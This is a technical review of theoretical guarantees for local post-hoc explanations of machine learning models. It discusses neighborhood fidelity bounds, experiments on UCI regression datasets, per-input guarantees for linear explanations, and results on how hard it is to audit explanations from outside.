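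This doesn't follow, because an upper bound limits only how large the error can be. Suppose the true function is y = sin(100x) and the model has learned it exactly. In neighborhoods with σ = 1 the function oscillates many times, the best line is almost flat, and the MNF is about 0.5. The two MNF terms in the theorem then add up to about 3, although the test error is zero. Narrower neighborhoods would lower the MNF but raise ρ_S. The theorem does support the other half of the claim, that a model with a low training error and accurate explanations over wide neighborhoods has a better guarantee.

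The workshop paper by Plumb and colleagues provides some evidence from actual models, neural networks trained with and without a penalty for being hard to explain. On a dataset of red wine ratings, the penalty cut the NF of LIME's explanations from 0.033 to 0.0025, but the test error barely moved, from 0.65 to 0.64 with a standard error of 0.06. In a longer paper with the same title, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) reported that the penalty lowered the prediction error on three datasets and left it similar on the other regression tasks. Making a model easier to explain may therefore improve its predictions a little, but a high explanation error is a poor indicator that a model predicts badly.

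Being hard to explain also differs from being complex by some familiar measures. Plumb, Perer and colleagues give the example of a linear model with very large coefficients. Its output changes steeply, so it counts as complex under smoothness measures, but a linear explanation fits it perfectly.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a function with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple. They call an explanation informative if learning it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions that f could still be. The gradient at a single point is uninformative if f is known only to be differentiable, but it can become informative if it is guaranteed to hold across a region around the point. The conjecture agrees with the supported half of Theorem 1, since both are claims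 that explainable functions are simple, but it gives no reason to think that a complicated function predicts badly.

### High dimensions, separate data and averages

Li and colleagues concede that for images, which have very many features, neighborhoods of practical width can overlap so little that Theorem 1 becomes trivial. They add that local regression has the same weakness, since the sample it requires grows exponentially with the number of features, and that their experiments on smaller datasets found enough overlap. According to *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), an outside auditor may also need an impractically large number of queries to verify a company's explanations when the data has many features.

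To compute the bound in Theorem 1, one also needs the test MNF, which requires new inputs from the data distribution and the outputs of f on them, but no labels. Li and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require new inputs, but it limits the error of the explanations instead of the error of f. If one predicts y at x by drawing a random source point nearby and using its explanation, the expected squared error is at most twice the training error of f, plus twice the train MNF, plus the complexity term of Theorem 2 and the allowance. Someone who intends to deploy f still needs to know how far f departs from its explanations on new data.

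Li and colleagues point out that Theorem 2, which bounds test MNF by train MNF, cannot be used to get that information. Theorem 2 holds only if f was fixed before S was drawn, but in Theorem 1 f is trained on S. If f depends on S, a valid bound has to cover every model that training might have produced, so it depends on the complexity of the model class, which Theorem 1 was designed to avoid. For the same reason, Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for explanations of a model that are made with its own training data.

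Both theorems bound averages. If the test MNF is 0.01, up to 1% of the pairs of source and target points could still have a squared error of 1, and the theorem doesn't identify them. Li and colleagues respond that average accuracy has the same defect and is still the central measure of a model's performance. That defense is fair when someone is comparing two explainers, but less so for a patient or loan applicant who receives a single explanation.

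Guarantees for a single explanation exist where the user can generate fresh points around the input, as LIME does. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, use linear functions of at most k yes-or-no features that must match the model's output exactly at the input. Their guarantee limits how much the model's output varies among inputs with the same explanation score. With high probability, this variation is at most slightly more than the lowest achievable fitting error on the sample, times a factor that depends on the neighborhood. The factor is 2^k for the widest neighborhood and approaches 1 for tight ones. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features.

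## The experiments, and what later researchers have found

Li and colleagues tested their theory on five regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare learning methods. They rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then trained some neural networks normally and others with ExpO, a penalty that Plumb and colleagues had developed for models that are hard to explain. ExpO pushes NF down during training, and Li and colleagues found that it also lowered MNF on every dataset.

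The explanations were linear functions fitted by the weighted regression that minimizes train MNF. The neighborhoods were bell curves whose widths ranged from the smallest distance between two data points to half the largest.

### How fast ρ_S grows

The bounds improve with more data only if the disjointedness factor ρ_S grows more slowly than √m, so Li and colleagues measured its growth using their sampling estimate with 10m draws. Each draw gives a value between 1 and √m, so the standard error is at most 0.16 regardless of the number of features. Each draw also requires m density evaluations, so the total is 10m², or a billion for 10,000 data points.

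Li and colleagues plotted the logarithm of ρ_S against the logarithm of m and took the overall slope as the growth exponent. Identical neighborhoods would give a slope of 0 and disjoint ones a slope of 0.5. Narrow neighborhoods gave large exponents. With very wide neighborhoods, the explanations became nearly the same linear function everywhere. At some intermediate widths, ρ_S grew roughly as m^0.2 and MNF had not yet risen sharply.

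At that rate, the complexity term in both bounds shrinks as m^(−0.3), ignoring the logarithm. Ten times as much data halves the term, whereas for a single linear function it would reduce it by a factor of 3.2. Reducing the term to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a single linear function.

The exponent also describes only the sample sizes in these datasets, since ρ_S can level off in much larger samples.

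### Wider neighborhoods and unseen data

For the second experiment, Li and colleagues split the held-out data in half, fitted the explanations on one half and measured MNF on both. The networks had not been trained on any of this data, so the experiment meets Theorem 2's condition that the model must not depend on the explainer's data.

Test MNF was higher than train MNF, so the explanations did overfit. In most of the plots the gap narrowed as the neighborhoods widened, as Theorem 2 suggests. Train MNF rose steadily with width, but on every dataset test MNF fell over some range of widths.

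Li and colleagues used the same width to fit the explanations and to score them, so widening the neighborhood also made the test harder, because each line had to match the model farther from its source point. Where test MNF still fell, the extra data behind each line more than made up for the added distance. Choosing the width well takes held-out points, since choosing by train MNF would always lead to the narrowest neighborhoods.

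On two datasets, Day and Music, test MNF instead rose at first, then fell and leveled off as the neighborhoods became very wide. The relationship between inputs and outputs in Day is close to linear, so Li and colleagues suggest that a single linear function approximates the network well across all inputs, and they suspect something similar for Music. This would explain the fall but not the initial rise. If they are right, local explanations add little on these datasets.

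Li and colleagues tested no image models or classifiers, and they didn't run MAPLE or RL-LIM, the methods that had prompted the question of overfitting. Their own explainer minimizes train MNF directly, which makes it the most favorable case for Theorem 2, so the results don't show how large the gap is for MAPLE. The plots show ρ_S and MNF but not the networks' prediction errors. They therefore support the assumptions that make Theorem 1 useful, but they don't test whether networks that are easier to explain predict better on new data.

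### A guarantee for each input

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite the ICLR paper as one of several works that use fidelity error, the average squared difference between a model and its explanation around an input. Their version is NF, not MNF, at a single source point, divided by four. Their central inequality does not depend on either of the 2021 theorems.

Koriche and colleagues describe a loan applicant whom a model gives an 8% interest rate. The explanation uses two yes-or-no features. A low debt ratio takes 3 points off the rate, and a credit history of under ten years adds 11. The contributions must add up to exactly 8, and if the explanation is good, other applicants with the same total should get a rate near 8%. Koriche and colleagues call the average squared departure from 8% among these applicants, divided by four, the relevance error.

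Minimizing the relevance error exactly is intractable for neural networks, because it requires searching over sets of features and counting over exponentially many inputs. Koriche and colleagues minimize the fidelity error instead and prove that this also limits the relevance error. The explanation predicts 8% for applicants with the same total, so its error on them is the relevance error. If these applicants make up at least a share p of the neighborhood, the relevance error is at most the fidelity error divided by p.

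The share p depends on how tightly the neighborhood surrounds the input. If the explanation uses five features and each keeps its value with probability 88%, all five stay the same 53% of the time, so the relevance error is at most 1.9 times the fidelity error. If each feature keeps its value only 73% of the time, the limit rises to 4.8 times. A low relevance error doesn't guarantee a low fidelity error, since the explanation can still fit badly elsewhere in the neighborhood.

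Koriche and colleagues can work with each input separately, rather than only on average as in Theorem 2, because they can generate as many inputs around the applicant as they like. Each explanation has its own sample, so the overlap between neighborhoods doesn't matter.

However, Koriche and colleagues change each feature independently of the others, so the generated applicants can be unrealistic, combining values that never occur together. This weakness of NF led Li and colleagues to argue for MNF.

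Koriche and colleagues did test MAPLE, but for other properties. MAPLE gives every feature a weight, so it always exceeded the study's limit on the number of features, and its explanations often failed to reproduce the model's output at the input being explained. LIME kept to the limit but also missed the model's output. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the researchers' own methods, but their methods consistently had a lower relevance error.

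### What an explanation reveals about the model

Günther and colleagues assume that the explanation is computed perfectly and ask how much anyone can learn from it about f, a problem that more data would not solve. They use the same measure of complexity as Li and colleagues but do not cite them.

An explanation is informative in the paper's sense if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions that f could still be, once the user knows f's output at the point x₀. A gradient may not be informative in this sense. Suppose f could be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, and the explanation is its gradient at x₀. Draw a random sample, label it at random, and pick the function that fits the labels best among those with the right output at x₀. This function can be changed inside a tiny ball around x₀ that contains no sample points, so that its gradient at x₀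 matches that of f. It still fits the labels just as well. The gradient therefore rules out many functions without lowering the Rademacher complexity of the set.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Shapley-value explanations are uninformative if f could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth is limited and the sample is large enough.

Under both the 2021 bounds and the theory of Günther and colleagues, an explanation is worth more if it holds across a region, but the two theories give different results for some functions. One example is a function that stays within 0.01 of a straight line but has tiny, steep wiggles. Its gradient at any one point depends on the wiggles, and Günther and colleagues prove that gradient explanations are uninformative for the class of such functions. Yet using the straight line as the explanation gives an MNF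 below 0.0001 however wide the neighborhoods are, so the function is very easy to explain by the standard of Theorem 1. The results differ because Li and colleagues fit a line to a whole region, while a gradient depends only on the immediate surroundings of one point.

The definition of "informative" is also stricter than the everyday meaning. An anchor is an explanation that gives a rule, such as a range of incomes and ages within which most applicants get the same decision. Günther and colleagues show that if f could be a tree of any depth, an anchor is informative when it holds for all the inputs it covers, but not when it holds for 98% of them. This is because a deep tree can fit any finite sample using leaves so small that the 98% figure doesn't change. But someone who knows the rule can still correctly predict the decision for a random input in that range 98% of the time.

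The same reasoning probably applies to a low test MNF, which is also an average. With a low test MNF, f could still do almost anything on a tiny fraction of inputs, so the result would count as uninformative if f could be any differentiable function. It would still help a user predict the model's output on typical inputs, which is the subject of Theorem 2. The negative results therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they show that an average guarantee can exclude very little when nothing else is known about the model.

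Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could satisfy this right unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable.

### Checking explanations from outside

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (NeurIPS 2024), Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg work out how much data an outsider needs to check a developer's assurance. Their July 2024 preprint doesn't cite Li and colleagues.

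They imagine a company that screens job applications and might invent flattering explanations for its decisions. An auditor sees a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that should match the company's model there. It is unacceptable if the classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the data in that region. The auditor has to estimate how common unacceptable explanations are.

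The number of data points an auditor needs depends on what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality (λ), the share of all data that falls in the smallest region. For any auditing method and almost any data distribution, there are a model and a set of explanations for which an auditor with roughly 1/λ data points or fewer will get a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. About 1/λ points, multiplied by a factor for the desired accuracy, are enough. The auditor splits the sample in two and checks the explanations from one half against the decisions in the other, much as Li and colleagues did in their experiment.

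The same number appears in the 2021 theory, where ρ_S² equals 1/λ if every neighborhood holds the same share of the data. The complexity term in Theorem 2 becomes small only when the sample is much larger than ρ_S². The two measures differ when the regions are unequal, because a single tiny region makes λ tiny but hardly affects ρ_S, which depends on the whole sample.

In high dimensions λ can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, where the inner and outer spheres share one label and the middle sphere has the other. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere applies within a ball, it must either be wrong on at least a sixth of the data in that ball or cover at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

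A user can still measure test MNF on fresh points, because that user can request an explanation at any source point, including one right next to a fresh data point, and wants only an average over all pairs. The auditor gets explanations only at the sampled points and has to judge each one separately, which requires other data in the same region.

The auditing result also addresses a question the 2021 paper leaves open, which is whether the explanations are good or bad when the bound in Theorem 2 is large. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that when regions are small, there are cases in which nobody could tell from the sample alone. They conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can't establish trust in a complex model, and that an auditor needs more access to it. In their view, even a successful audit would not be sufficient, because explanations that match the model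 can still mislead in other ways.

A later result suggests that access to the model may not be enough either. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to predict the share of data near each point that has a given label. For an explanation of the form "everything near here gets label 1", this share is the explanation's accuracy, so their theory applies directly to auditing such explanations. They build on Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's work and do not cite Li and colleagues.

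The amount of data required depends on how many points one can choose so that none lies in the neighborhood of another. There are two such counts, each with an added condition. In the first, the class of possible models must be able to give the chosen points every combination of labels. In the second, each chosen point must have a neighbor with the opposite label. Learning is possible exactly when both counts are finite, and the sample needed grows roughly in proportion to their sum. If every neighborhood covers all inputs, both counts are at most 1 and the task is to estimate a single average. Many small, separate neighborhoods make the counts large, which Bressan and colleagues see as further support for the negative result on auditing.

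The second count matters even when the learner knows the model completely, because the share of nearby data with a given label depends on where the data fall, which isn't in the model's code. An auditor with full access to the model would still need many real inputs if the neighborhoods were small and mixed.

Much like ρ_S² in Li and colleagues' work, these counts measure the number of effectively separate pieces. Bressan and colleagues prove that their sample sizes are nearly the smallest possible, which Li and colleagues did not attempt for their bounds. However, ρ_S works with neighborhoods that fade out gradually, and the 2021 theorems cover linear explanations. Bressan and colleagues leave both extensions to future work.
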